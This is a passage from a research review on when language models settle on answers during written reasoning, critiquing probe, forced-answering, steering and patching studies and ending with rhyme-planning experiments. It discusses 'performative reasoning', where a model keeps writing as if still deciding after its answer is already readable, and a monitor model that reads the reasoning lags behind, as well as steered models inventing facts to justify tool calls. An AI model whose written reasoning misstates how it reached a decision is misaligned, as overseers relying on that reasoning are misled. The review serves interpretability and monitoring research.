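Early success on CSQA and MMLU is a partial positive control, because the same adapter, trained on the same small share of early states, could read something about the answer in those tasks. But nine of the 12 tasks have option letters as answers, and eight of those tasks contributed training data, while only Parity uses "even" and "odd". The adapter may therefore have been trained on up to eight times as many early examples of letters as of "even" and "odd", so it could read early letters and still miss an early "even".

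The fixed answer sets can also hint at the right answer. GSM8K, MATH and AIME normally ask for a free answer, so Xu and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write wrong options. One MATH problem asks for four numbers, and the right answer is 1, −16, −4 and 43. Three of the four wrong options differ from it only in the sign of one or two numbers. Choosing the most common number in each place across the five options gives 1, −16, either 4 or −4, and 43, which leaves only the right answer and one other option. A probe could use this kind of cue even if the model hasn't solved the problem.

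Multiple-choice options can also make an answer seem to appear later than it does. A model may work out that a house needs 100 cases of shingles well before it checks which letter stands for 100. A probe for the letter would then detect when the model matches its result to an option.

Xu and colleagues report no text-only baseline, shuffled labels, control task or planted signal. A text-only baseline would matter most for the early hints on CSQA, since the question and options alone may be enough to predict the model's choice. The early result on Parity is null, so a planted signal would be most useful there.

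In *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision*, Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) ran some of these controls on a similar task. Their DecisionDepth problems involve several candidates and a chain of rules. Every candidate plays the same role in the prompt, so no surface cue reveals the answer. Qwen3.5-4B solved 98.7% of the problems with written reasoning. Before the reasoning started, a rank-4 probe identified the answer in 17.8% of cases, which is about chance.

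Han and colleagues trained four probes of increasing size, the largest with 6.3 million weights, on hidden states from before the reasoning. Accuracy on the training examples rose from 30% to 96% as the probes grew, but accuracy on new examples stayed between 16% and 19%. The researchers also planted the correct answer in the hidden states at later positions, just before the model mentioned a wrong candidate. The rank-4 probe found it in 97.5% of cases at full strength, 31.7% at a tenth and 24.9% at a thirtieth, compared with 22.1% when they planted nothing. The probe could therefore detect a fairly weak signal in the direction they chose. This makes it less likely that the probe missed an answer that was present on problems of this type, though a model could represent its answer in some other direction.

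### Earlier answers in larger models

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, found that some answers are readable almost from the start. They studied DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, and GPT-OSS, with 120 billion, and compared three ways of predicting the final answer from partial reasoning:

- An attention probe reads all the hidden states so far at one layer and learns how much weight to give each position.
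- Forced answering cuts the reasoning off and makes the model choose an option immediately.
- A monitor, which is another language model, reads the partial reasoning and reports which option it points to, if any.

On MMLU, the probe and the forced answers were accurate from the beginning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy later. Boppana and colleagues call this performative reasoning, meaning that the model keeps writing as if it were still working out an answer that a probe can already decode from its hidden states. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions, all three methods were much less accurate at first and improved gradually.

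The study measured the contrast between easy and hard questions by comparing how fast the probe's accuracy and the monitor's rose. For DeepSeek-R1, the average difference between the slopes was 0.417 on MMLU and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For GPT-OSS, the values were 0.435 and 0.227, a much weaker contrast. This measure does not capture constant gaps in accuracy. If the probe stayed 20 points ahead of the monitor throughout, the difference between the slopes would be zero.

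The monitor doesn't provide a text-only baseline either, because it is instructed not to solve the question. For one MMLU question, about what "New World Order" meant, the probe's confidence in DeepSeek-R1's choice was above 90% from the first step. Someone who knew the history could have made the same prediction from the question alone. The gap between probe and monitor shows that the model hadn't yet stated its answer, but it doesn't show that the hidden states revealed more about the answer than the question did.

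Han and colleagues trained an attention probe on Qwen3-8B and tested it on 467 MMLU questions, 102 of which the model got wrong. On those 102, the probe predicted the model's wrong answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer 11.5% of the time. A probe that solved the questions itself would have favoured the correct answers. The probe was therefore using information specific to the model's response, although some of the positions it used came after the model had stated its answer.

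Probe design may explain part of the difference between these studies and Tele-Lens. On DeepSeek-R1's MMLU responses, Boppana and colleagues' attention probe averaged 88.0% accuracy. A linear probe that read one position at a time scored 31.9%, little better than the 28.2% of an attention probe trained on random labels. Boppana and colleagues suggest that only certain tokens carry the answer. If so, a single-state probe like Tele-Lens would often miss an answer stored at an earlier position, even if the model could still retrieve it through attention.

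Han and colleagues' attempt to reproduce the early answers on a smaller model supports the same conclusion. Their probe pools only the last 64 tokens of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's reasoning. A quarter of the way through, it scored 29.4% on MMLU questions, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. Boppana and colleagues' probe, which could read everything so far, averaged 64.5% on the same model. But theirs is an attention probe, which can combine clues from many positions in ways the model never does, so its higher score doesn't show that the model had combined them into an answer.

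Reasoning models often reach an answer, check it and then try another approach, so one chain can contain several intermediate answers. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained a probe to predict whether the next intermediate answer would be correct. For an 8-billion-parameter model on MATH, the probe's accuracy peaked at 79% and was 14 points lower when only 10% of the text leading up to the answer was complete.

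The probe's early accuracy of 65% is weak evidence of foresight, because about 77% of this model's intermediate answers were correct and always guessing "correct" would have scored higher. The AUC of 0.84 at the end of each attempt is better evidence, since AUC doesn't reward constant guesses. But the probe only predicts whether the model's answer will be correct, not which answer it will give, so it can't show when that answer becomes readable.

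### What difficulty explains

A model's final answer can be readable from the start if the model can answer without writing anything, but if it needs intermediate results, the answer can't be readable until it has them. This accounts for the contrast between MMLU, where Qwen3-32B was right 78.8% of the time when answering directly, and Parity, where it was right 46.8% of the time. It also fits the apparently conflicting findings that Xu and colleagues set out to explain, because the earlier studies used different kinds of task.

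Difficulty depends on the model as well as the question. Among the models that Boppana and colleagues trained attention probes on, average accuracy on MMLU rose from 55.4% for a 1.5-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 to 73.4% for a 32-billion-parameter version and 88.0% for the full model. The larger models can probably answer more of the questions without written reasoning. In *The Last Word Often Wins* (2026), researchers stopped two small Qwen models after each step of a GSM8K problem and asked for the answer. The models' answers were not fixed early, and accuracy depended on how much of the reasoning was complete.

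*Why2Speak* (2026) probes a model's hidden states for its decision to act or abstain. It is one of the clearest examples of a decision becoming readable late in the reasoning because it includes a text-only baseline, which had an AUC of 0.631. The hidden-state probes reached only 0.64 to 0.68 through the first three quarters of the reasoning, then 0.976 at the end. *Why2Speak* warns that this last score may come from information the model copied from its own written explanation.

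Other results don't fit a simple rule that answers appear later on harder problems. In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut off three models' reasoning after every sentence, forced them to answer, and looked for the sentence that raised the model's confidence the most. In gpt-oss-20b's responses to MATH problems, this rise was typically 4.6 times larger than the next largest, so the answer usually appeared suddenly.

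The gradual curves that Boppana and colleagues found on GPQA-Diamond could come from sudden changes in individual responses. If each response jumps from a guess to a settled answer at a different point, the average over many responses still rises smoothly. An average curve therefore can't show whether a model builds up its answer gradually.

The position of the jump depended more on the model than on the task. Across the same four sets of maths, logic and science problems, a Gemma model typically reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and gpt-oss-20b after 43% to 68%. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) reports that even on harder benchmarks, about 32% to 67% of reasoning tokens came after the last change in the model's forced answer.

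Percentages like these depend on both how long a model takes to reach its answer and how much it writes afterwards. Suppose two models each solve a problem in 1,000 tokens, then one writes 500 tokens of checks and the other writes 4,000. The first reaches its answer 67% of the way through its text and the second 20% of the way through. Part of the difference between Gemma and gpt-oss-20b may be how much they write after reaching the answer. The same applies to Tele-Lens, whose 7B model writes about an eighth as much as Qwen3-32B. The number of tokens or steps before the jump would be a better measure of how early a model reaches its answer.

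Scalena and colleagues also excluded all responses to problems that the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and those in which reasoning raised its confidence by less than 0.5. This removed the easiest cases, where the answer would have been available from the start, which made difficulty look less important. It also meant that confidence rose by at least 0.5 in every remaining response.

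Forced answering also identifies a different moment than a probe does. It finds when the text so far is enough for the model to produce its final answer. Because the model does extra computation when it has to answer, it may not have represented that answer beforehand. *When Does a Language Model Commit?* (2026) takes a similar approach without a trained probe, tracking the probability the model gives to each possible answer as a continuation. On an easy question, such methods can find an answer at the first token even if the model would only have worked it out when asked.

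### The final answer or the next word?

Written reasoning often mentions several possible answers before choosing one. Just before a model writes one of these answers, its hidden state has to contain the information needed to write it. A probe for the final answer may therefore succeed because the model is about to mention that answer, whether or not it has chosen an answer yet.

On DecisionDepth, Han and colleagues found that the final answer became readable only shortly before Qwen3.5-4B wrote it in its conclusion. Their probe identified the answer in 18.2% of cases at 16 tokens before that point, 39.3% at four tokens and 85.7% at one token. Two tokens after the model had written the answer, accuracy had fallen to 38.9%.

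They then trained two probes at the token just before the model first named a wrong candidate, one to predict that candidate and the other to predict the final answer. For DecisionDepth, they used only positions before the first mention of the correct answer. The table gives each probe's accuracy, with chance in brackets.

| Model and task | Next candidate named | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
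| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Logical Deduction | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) |

At these positions, the states clearly encode the candidate the model is about to mention, but the probe finds little or no information about the final answer. The results cover only correct responses that mention a wrong candidate, so they don't show whether the same is true of responses that go straight to the answer.

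Qwen3-8B's responses to MMLU questions showed the opposite pattern. An attention probe beat guessing the most common letter by 62.8 percentage points for the final answer, but by only 23.0 points for the next letter mentioned. Even before the model had referred to any option, the probe led by 40.2 points on the final answer. The upcoming word can't explain this result. Han and colleagues changed the task, the model, the positions and the probe together, so they can't say which change reversed the pattern. When they tried the attention probe on DecisionDepth, it didn't learn to predict even the next candidate.

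The early hints that Tele-Lens finds on CSQA probably don't come from upcoming words either. In its first five tokens, Qwen3-32B is usually still writing an opening phrase and isn't about to name an option. The jump at the end of Parity is more ambiguous, because the model writes "even" or "odd" within a sentence or two of finishing the count. The probe may be detecting the count, the word the model is about to write, or both.

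## Does changing the decoded answer change what the model does?

A probe that passes every control for capacity and surface cues still can't show that the model uses the decoded information. To test this, researchers change that information and check whether the output changes too.

### Information that a model carries but doesn't use

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, then probed their sentence vectors for the tense of the main verb. They trained some networks only on past-tense sentences, where tense can't help with the task. With one network design, the probe scored 82.9% after ordinary training and 82.8% after past-tense training on the same number of examples. Chance is 50%. Most of the information about tense came from the pretrained word vectors the networks started with.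 When the networks started with random word vectors instead, the scores fell to 63.8% and 63.1%.

In an artificial version of the task, the network only had to compare the first letters of two strings. The researchers inserted the letter "c" into half of the strings at random, and a probe could still identify which strings contained it with accuracy well above chance. Language models are even more likely to carry information that a given answer doesn't need, because almost any feature of a text helps to predict some later word.

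Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing information. They trained a linear classifier to predict a property, such as part of speech, from BERT's last hidden states. Then they deleted the part of each state h that the classifier could read, so that its weights W gave zero on the result:

W h′ = 0

A new classifier can often still predict the property from what is left, so they repeated the two steps until no classifier was appreciably more accurate than guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. The table shows percentages for four of their six properties.

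| Property | Probe accuracy (most common label) | BERT's word prediction | After removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Part of speech, coarse | 92.3 (31.8) | 94.1 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named entities | 93.5 (86.1) | 94.0 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Grammatical relations | 76.0 (11.4) | 94.1 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Phrase starts | 85.1 (59.3) | 94.0 | 94.2 | 93.8 |

BERT clearly used part of speech, since removing it did far more damage than removing random directions. The random control matters for grammatical relations because removing them took out 738 of the state's 768 dimensions, and removing that many random directions was almost as harmful. Phrase starts were easy to decode, but removing them did no harm.

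That result applies only to the last layer and to words that BERT could see. When the researchers masked the word, removing information about phrase starts lowered accuracy from 57.7% to 56.9%, while removing random directions lowered it to 57.5%. BERT may therefore have made slight use of that information. Elazar and colleagues also found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and how much removing a property damaged BERT's predictions, but six properties are too few to establish this.

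A model can also fail to use information it contains and needs. In one task reported in *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the correct answer in 73.9% of cases where the model gave a wrong one, compared with about 2% by chance. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in image models that count objects, patching some middle-layer states changed the count even though probes could read little about the count from them.

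### How a steering test works

Steering adds a direction w to the hidden state with strength α:

h′ = h + αw

A common choice for w is the difference of means, the average hidden state before one answer minus the average before the other.

A large enough push in any direction can damage the model. On a balanced yes-or-no task, a model reduced to guessing changes its answer about half the time, so a 50% flip rate proves nothing by itself. The usual control is a norm-matched orthogonal baseline, a random direction r with the same length as w and no component along it:

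r · w = 0 and ‖r‖ = ‖w‖

Merzouk and colleagues' length steering had no random-direction control. Such a control is fairly easy to beat, though, because a hidden state has thousands of dimensions and a random direction may mostly miss those that later layers respond to. A stricter control would split ordinary prompts by an unrelated property, take the difference between the two groups' mean hidden states, and rescale it to the norm of w.

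Steering that damages the model's output can also distort flip rates. *A Comparative Analysis of Sparse Autoencoder and Activation Difference* (2025) reports that constant steering can make a model repeat a word over and over. Researchers usually drop responses with no readable answer before calculating the flip rate. If steering leaves 60 of 100 responses without a readable answer and flips 30 of the other 40, the reported rate is 75%, although only 30% of all responses flipped.

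A steering test can fail because the model doesn't use the information or because the probe found the wrong direction for it. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) separates these explanations by probing Llama-2-7B for people's birth years, for which earlier work had found a direction that changes the output. If a probe's direction fails to steer the model there, the probe found the wrong direction.

Even a successful probe direction can mix information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B into features, which are simpler directions learned by a separate network. They ranked the features twice, by their weight in the probe and by their effect on the model's choice between "True" and "False". Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Deleting these shared features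 changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that ranked high only by probe weight and 1% for random features.

### Steering yes-or-no answers

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, applied these ideas to written reasoning in five instruction-tuned models from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, on four yes-or-no tasks. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". They averaged the hidden states at the final colon, before any reasoning, separately for examples where the model went on to answer "yes" and "no", and used the difference between the two averages as the probe's direction. The probe scored each test example by the cosine similarity between its hidden state and this direction. The answer options, labeled A and B, were in random order, so a preference for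 one letter can't explain the results.

The table shows the range of AUCs across the five models, and how many percentage points written reasoning added to accuracy on average.

| Task | Example | Probe AUC | Gain from reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | Does a sentence about Iwo Jima with an iPhone contain an anachronism? | 0.988–1.000 | 1.2 |
| Social Chemistry | Is "keeping things clean" appropriate? | 0.993–0.998 | −0.2 |
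| Sports Understanding | Is "Kylian Mbappe went in studs up" plausible? | 0.808–0.961 | 9.4 |
| Logical Deduction | Which of three books is leftmost? | 0.688–0.878 | 9.7 |

Probes could decode the answer almost perfectly on the two tasks where reasoning hardly helped. Cox and colleagues conclude that on Logical Deduction, the models work out the answer during the reasoning. But larger gains from reasoning did not consistently go with worse probe performance. Reasoning helped almost as much on Sports Understanding as on Logical Deduction, yet the probes did much better on Sports Understanding. On Logical Deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained the most from reasoning (24.2 points) and also had the highest probe AUC.

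To test whether the models needed their reasoning, the researchers took 50 correct responses for each model and task, replaced the reasoning with "..." and asked for the answer. In 18 of the 20 model-task combinations, at most 20% of the answers changed. The two exceptions were on Sports Understanding, where 52% of answers changed for Gemma 2 9B and 32% for the smallest Qwen model.

When the researchers instead inserted reasoning that pointed to the wrong answer, the models changed their answers more readily. On Anachronisms, 52% to 78% of the answers changed, even though a probe could read the original answer almost perfectly before the reasoning began. If the models had settled on an answer before reasoning, a few contrary sentences often changed it.

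Cox and colleagues took responses that had been correct and steered the models towards the opposite answer, with strengths up to 20. Steering along the probe's direction flipped more answers than the baseline of random orthogonal directions for every model and task. The gap was largest for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, mainly because random directions affected them less. In the smaller models, random steering also flipped many answers, and their flip rates generally levelled off around 50%.

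The baseline used 50 random test examples, including ones the model had answered wrongly. Wrong answers are probably less stable, so this may have raised the baseline and made the comparison stricter. A bigger problem is that Cox and colleagues left unreadable responses out of the flip rates. Most of their tests stopped before the maximum strength because too few readable answers remained, so the results at moderate strengths are the most informative.

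Another language model judged the reasoning behind the flipped answers. Sometimes a steered model invented a premise, as when it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player and concluded that a sentence about him was plausible. At other times, it stated true premises and drew a conclusion that didn't follow. In one response, it wrote that limes were the cheapest fruit and then called the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

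Cox and colleagues argue that inventing a suitable premise requires intact reasoning, so the flips aren't just a result of damage. This is reasonable for the responses that did invent such a premise, but they were a minority. In a random sample of 200 judged responses, 47 had false premises that supported the conclusion, 40 had true premises that didn't support it, and five were judged sound. The other 108, more than half, had false premises and a conclusion that didn't follow from them. These look like damaged reasoning, and such responses became more common as the push grew stronger.

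In an appendix, Cox and colleagues repeat the experiments on GPT-OSS-20B, which was trained to reason before answering. The probe's AUC exceeded 0.9 only on Anachronisms, and steering had a negligible effect on every task compared with the baseline. They suggest that such models rely more on their written reasoning. Anachronisms may be another case where the model doesn't use information that a probe can decode, but steering with a different direction might have worked.

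### Steering the decision to call a tool

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, studied how two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, choose between calling a tool and replying without one. Each model received a request and a list of tools, such as a weather service. Linear probes predicted the choice just before the first reasoning token, with an AUC above 0.95 in three of the four model-benchmark combinations and above 0.90 in the fourth. The AUC dipped early, about 5% of the way through the reasoning, and was close to 1 by the end. In more than 80% of cases, the probes' early predictions matched those at the end of the reasoning.

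Esakkiraja and colleagues report no text-only baseline, and both their benchmarks contain strong surface cues. In When2Call, the list of tools may be empty, which rules out a call. BFCL combines a set of requests that the tools can handle with a separate set that they can't. A predictor that sees only the text could do well by matching words in the request to words in the tool descriptions, or by recognising which set an example came from.

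They again steered with a difference of means from just before the reasoning. They tested 100 examples for each combination of model, benchmark and direction of the push. The table shows the share of decisions that flipped at the strongest push, with results for Qwen3-4B's non-reasoning mode in brackets.

| Model and benchmark | From a call to no call | From no call to a call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% (18%) | 62% (29%) |
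| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% (20%) | 53% (27%) |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

The paper's abstract gives the range as 7% to 79%. Pushing GLM-Z1-9B's activations along this direction usually didn't change its choice on When2Call, so an early preference that a probe can decode isn't always easy to change this way.

When steering added a tool call, the model's reasoning usually justified the call. Two language models judged the responses and agreed on 58 of Qwen3-4B's new calls on When2Call. In 53 of these, the model had invented facts or user wishes, and in the other five it had dismissed an obvious obstacle. One user asked for the song "Baby Shark", but the only tool available was a volume control. Without steering, the model explained that it couldn't play the song. With steering, it concluded that it should set the volume to 100.

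When steering removed a tool call, the reasoning more often became hesitant than inventive. The judges agreed on 27 of the calls removed from Qwen3-4B on When2Call, and 18 of those mainly showed longer deliberation. In one, the model repeatedly considered whether to add a state to the city name "Pleasanton", then decided to ask the user.

The steering experiment had only one control, a direction of similar norm for "true" versus "false" from an unrelated logic task. It flipped no decisions, which makes it unlikely that an arbitrary push of that size would change the choice. However, Esakkiraja and colleagues describe adding the control direction during generation, whereas they added the tool direction both during generation and while the model processed the prompt. They did not test random or orthogonal directions. A stricter control would use a direction that concerns tools but not the decision,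 such as one for the number of tools on the list.

The direction may also represent a general readiness to call tools. *Tunable Tool-Call Rates in LLM Agents via Representation Steering* (Chen, Siu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar direction in a version of Qwen3-4B that answers without a separate reasoning stage. The researchers built it from the probability that the model would begin a tool call immediately. Steering at strength 2 raised the share of questions with a call from 7% to 82%, and steering at −2 lowered it to zero. Steering along such a direction could change many decisions even if the direction doesn't encode a decision about any particular request.

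### From "decodable and steerable" to "decided in advance"

Cox and colleagues call an answer pre-committed if the model determines it before the written reasoning. The argument that these experiments show pre-commitment has five premises:

1. A probe can predict the final answer before the reasoning starts.
2. The probe reads the model's own answer, not just cues in the question.
3. Steering along the probe's direction changes the answer more than equally large pushes in other directions.
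4. Steering has this effect because it changes an answer that the model had already stored.
5. Without steering, the model takes its final answer from that store, and the reasoning doesn't decide it.

Prediction before the reasoning works well on three of Cox and colleagues' tasks and on the tool decisions, but it is near chance on Parity.

Some evidence suggests that Cox and colleagues' probes detect the model's own answers, not just the correct ones. On Anachronisms, the smallest Qwen model was right only 67.2% of the time, but its probe had an AUC of 0.988. Predicting the model's answers from the correct answers alone would have given an AUC of about 0.67, if the errors were split evenly between "yes" and "no" and few were unreadable responses. The probe must therefore have picked up whatever led the model to its wrong answers. This could still be something in the question, such as a type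 of word that makes the model say "yes", which a text-only baseline would detect.

The steering results support a causal effect, subject to the reservations about each baseline, but they don't show that steering changes a stored answer. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) explains three ways steering can affect later text: later tokens can attend to a changed prompt state, continued steering directly changes the states at generated positions, and any changed words become part of the context. Steering throughout a response combines all three.

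Cox and colleagues steered only the positions after the prompt. The hidden state at the prompt's final colon, where they had read the answer, stayed the same, and later tokens could still attend to it. The changes in the model's answer therefore can't come from editing an answer stored there. Steering may instead have pushed each sentence of the reasoning towards the opposite answer, or directly changed the probability of "yes" or "no" at the end.

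The judged responses fit both explanations. If steering changes each step, the model should write false premises that support the new answer, whereas if it changes only the last word, the model should write true premises and a conclusion that doesn't follow from them. Cox and colleagues reasonably argue from the second pattern that the reasoning doesn't produce the whole effect. But they acknowledge that their steering also covered the answer tokens, and they leave open whether it edits an answer the model had already committed to.

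The tool experiments also suggest that steering acts during the reasoning. Steering flipped Qwen3-4B's decisions more often with reasoning than without it. When steering added calls on When2Call, for example, decisions flipped in 62% of cases with reasoning and 29% without. There would be no obvious reason for this difference if the decision were complete before the reasoning, whereas a response with reasoning has hundreds of extra tokens at which steering can act.

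The decisions that steering flipped had also followed longer reasoning in the original, unsteered responses. This was true in all eight comparisons, although in one the difference was only seven tokens. On When2Call, Qwen3-4B had written an average of 420 reasoning tokens before the decisions that steering changed to a tool call, and 158 before those it didn't change. Steering may have worked mainly where the model was least decided. But longer reasoning also gives steering more tokens to act on, and these comparisons can't separate the two explanations.

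The last premise is that an unsteered model answers from the stored decision. The removal test seems to support this, but as with forced answering, the model may work out an easy answer only when asked. "Was there an iPhone at Iwo Jima?" is no harder to answer at the end of the reasoning than at the start, so the model could work out the answer twice without retrieving the first result.

On Logical Deduction, Qwen 2.5 3B kept its answer in all 50 removal tests, but the probe's AUC before the reasoning was only 0.690. The two figures cover different examples because the removal test used only correct responses. Still, the model could apparently produce many answers on demand that the probe couldn't read in advance.

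A model can also ignore its written reasoning without having an early answer. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) inserted a wrong step into Gemma 2 9B's reasoning and let it continue. It ended with a wrong answer in only 3.9% of cases on GSM8K, but in 64.5% on harder arithmetic with the same kinds of numerical errors. The small Qwen models in *The Last Word Often Wins* could give fewer than 4% of their eventually correct GSM8K answers after the first step. Gemma 2 9B is a different model, but it may well have lacked an early answer too and corrected the inserted errors by going back to the question.

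*Better Accuracies, Worse Reasoning* (2026) looked for pre-commitment without steering, in a model trained to imitate another model's medical reasoning. If the model chose its answer before reasoning, it should give that answer a high probability at the start, settle on it early and show no large dips in that probability later. The results went in the opposite direction. This rules out a simple version of pre-commitment for that model, though not for easier questions.

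These results do support the claim that, on some easy tasks, the prompt nearly determines the answer. Cox and colleagues sampled their responses, so an AUC close to 1 means that the exact wording of the reasoning rarely changed the outcome. But an outcome can be predictable without being stored in advance, just as the product of 17 and 23 is fixed before anyone multiplies them.

### Edits that would separate the explanations

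Restricting where steering acts would distinguish between the explanations. The table shows the result expected under each one, assuming that the steering is in the right direction and doesn't damage the model.

| Where steering acts | Model retrieves a stored answer | Steering changes each reasoning step | Steering changes the answer word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only at the end of the prompt | Many flips | Few flips | Few flips |
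| Only during the reasoning, stopping before the answer | Few flips | Many flips | Few flips |
| Only while the model writes the answer | Few flips | Few flips | Many flips |

Editing the hidden state at the end of the prompt is the most direct test of a stored answer, but that state also produces the first word of the reasoning, and a different first word can lead to a different argument. To remove this effect, the researcher could make the edit, feed the model its original reasoning word for word and then let it answer. If the answer still flips, the model must have used the edited state.

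A null result would be harder to interpret, because the model may have stored the answer at several prompt positions. Editing all of them would address this but would also change how the model represents the question. Editing the early answer should also have little effect if the question is easy enough for the model to answer again at the end.

Cox and colleagues suggest steering the model during its reasoning and turning the steering off before the final answer. If the answer no longer flipped, the steering had been acting on the answer word. If it still flipped, the researcher could give the steered reasoning to the unsteered model as ordinary text. A flip would then show that the words alone were enough to change the answer.

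Yap (2026) ran a version of this comparison in *Behavioral Steering in a 35B MoE Language Model via SAE-Decoded Probe Vectors*. Qwen 3.5-35B-A3B had to complete tasks and could either use tools or ask the user for help. Yap steered it towards acting independently and counted its tool calls, excluding requests for help. The effect sizes below are differences in means divided by the standard deviation.

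| When steering acted | Effect on tool calls | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and generation | 1.01 | below 0.0001 |
| Prompt only | 0.61 | 0.002 |
| Generation only | 0.02 | 0.511 |

Yap concludes that the model commits to asking or acting while it processes the prompt. This is the best evidence of early commitment among these steering studies, but it comes from 50 scenarios and one model. Three quarters of that model's layers are recurrent, meaning they carry a running summary of the text forward, so ordinary transformers may behave differently. Yap also steered every token of the prompt, including the task and the tool descriptions, so the edit may have changed how the model interpreted the task, and the model may then have used that interpretation to work out what to do.

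*Don't Ask* (2026) found the opposite pattern when a 3-billion-parameter Llama model rated itself on numerical scales. Steering the conversation before the question moved the probe's score by 9 to 16 standard deviations but barely changed most ratings. Steering from the question onwards produced 68% to 104% of the full effect. The model apparently formed most of its answer only when asked.

Cox and colleagues flipped many answers in experiments that resemble Yap's generation-only condition, which had no effect. The tasks and models differ too much for a direct comparison, but the contrast shows that we can steer a model's choice without learning when the model makes it.

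## Rhyming couplets: where probing and intervention disagree

Rhyming couplets make it easier to find out when a model settles on a word. The first line restricts the last word of the second to a short list, and the model has to write several other words before reaching it. Researchers can score the rhyme automatically by looking up the last word of each line in a pronouncing dictionary and comparing their final sounds. They can also change the required rhyme while barely changing the meaning, such as by replacing "fright" with "fear".

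A correct rhyme isn't evidence of planning, because the first line stays in the context and the model can look back at it. *I Have No Mouth, and I Must Rhyme* (2025) describes an attention head in Llama 3.2 that seems to do this. An attention head is a unit that selects earlier positions in the text and copies information from them. Just before the model writes the rhyme, this head attends to the word being rhymed and copies an approximate version of its sound. A model with such a head could improvise most of the line and choose the rhyme only at the end.

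### Rabbits and habits in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," and the model produced "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". According to Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), they had set out to show that the model didn't plan.

To trace where "rabbit" came from, the researchers used a cross-layer transcoder, a separate network that uses 30 million features to approximate the model's multi-layer perceptrons. Only a few features are active at a time, and many correspond to a recognisable concept. At the word "it", features for rhymes with "it" and "eet" were active. These activated features for "rabbit" and "habit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The "rabbit" features later made the model more likely to end the line with "rabbit".

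Because the transcoder imitates the model imperfectly, Lindsey and colleagues checked this account by changing the features in the model itself. When they suppressed the "rabbit" feature at the line break, the model wrote a line about "a powerful habit". When they added a "green" feature taken from another poem, the line ended in "green". They then tried suppressing "rabbit" and "habit" and adding "green" at each position in turn, and this affected the final word only when they did it at the line break.

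The features also influenced the words in between. The "rabbit" feature activated features for comparisons, which promoted the word "like", and suppressing it changed the sentence to one that suited "habit". In a random sample of 25 poems, adding the "rabbit" or "green" feature made the model end its line with that word 70% of the time. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light," it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

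This is strong evidence that Haiku can write towards a word represented at the line break. The suppression results suggest that it also does this without help, but Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed these features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan. Their position test also intervened only on features for whole words. Changing the rhyme sound at "it" might also have redirected the line.

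### What probes find at the line break

Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments, because neither Haiku nor its transcoder is public. Ma and Rui used simpler methods and 14 open models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines and had each model write its own. They then trained a linear probe for each layer and position to predict the last word of the model's line.

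In the largest model of each family, probes at the last word of the first line did best in early layers. Probes at the line break also did well, and both did much better than probes at positions in the second line. On ordinary text, by contrast, predictions improve as the target gets closer. The couplet results suggest that information about the rhyme is especially easy to read at the end of the first line.

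The advantage of the line break grew with model size. For each model, Ma and Rui subtracted the accuracy of the probe at the next token from that of the probe at the line break, and reported the largest difference at any layer. In Gemma-3, this difference rose from 0.11 at one billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In Qwen3 and Llama-3, it was clearly above zero in the largest model but not in those with eight billion parameters or fewer. Choosing the best layer inflates these figures, especially for larger models, which have more layers. But with 200 test couplets, this inflation can't account for a difference of 0.38.

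The probes may still be detecting the sound of the first line rather than a word the model has chosen. Ma and Rui report no text-only baseline, and comparing positions doesn't replace one, since the line break could encode the sound more clearly than later positions do.

### Patching "fear" into "fright"

Activation patching tests whether the model uses what the probe reads. One of Ma and Rui's experiments works like this:

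1. Run the model on a couplet whose first line ends in "fear", and save the hidden state at the line break after layer 33.
2. Run it on the same couplet with "fright" in place of "fear", and overwrite the state at the same position and layer with the saved one.
3. Let the model finish the second line, and check which word it rhymes with.

A patch counts as a success if the second line rhymes with "fear", as in "and hoped that someone would appear", which one model wrote after a patch to the last word of the first line. A patch at the line break leaves the word "fright" intact in the prompt, and later tokens can still attend to it. The two positions therefore conflict, and a rhyme with "fear" means that the line break had more influence on the rhyme than "fright" did.

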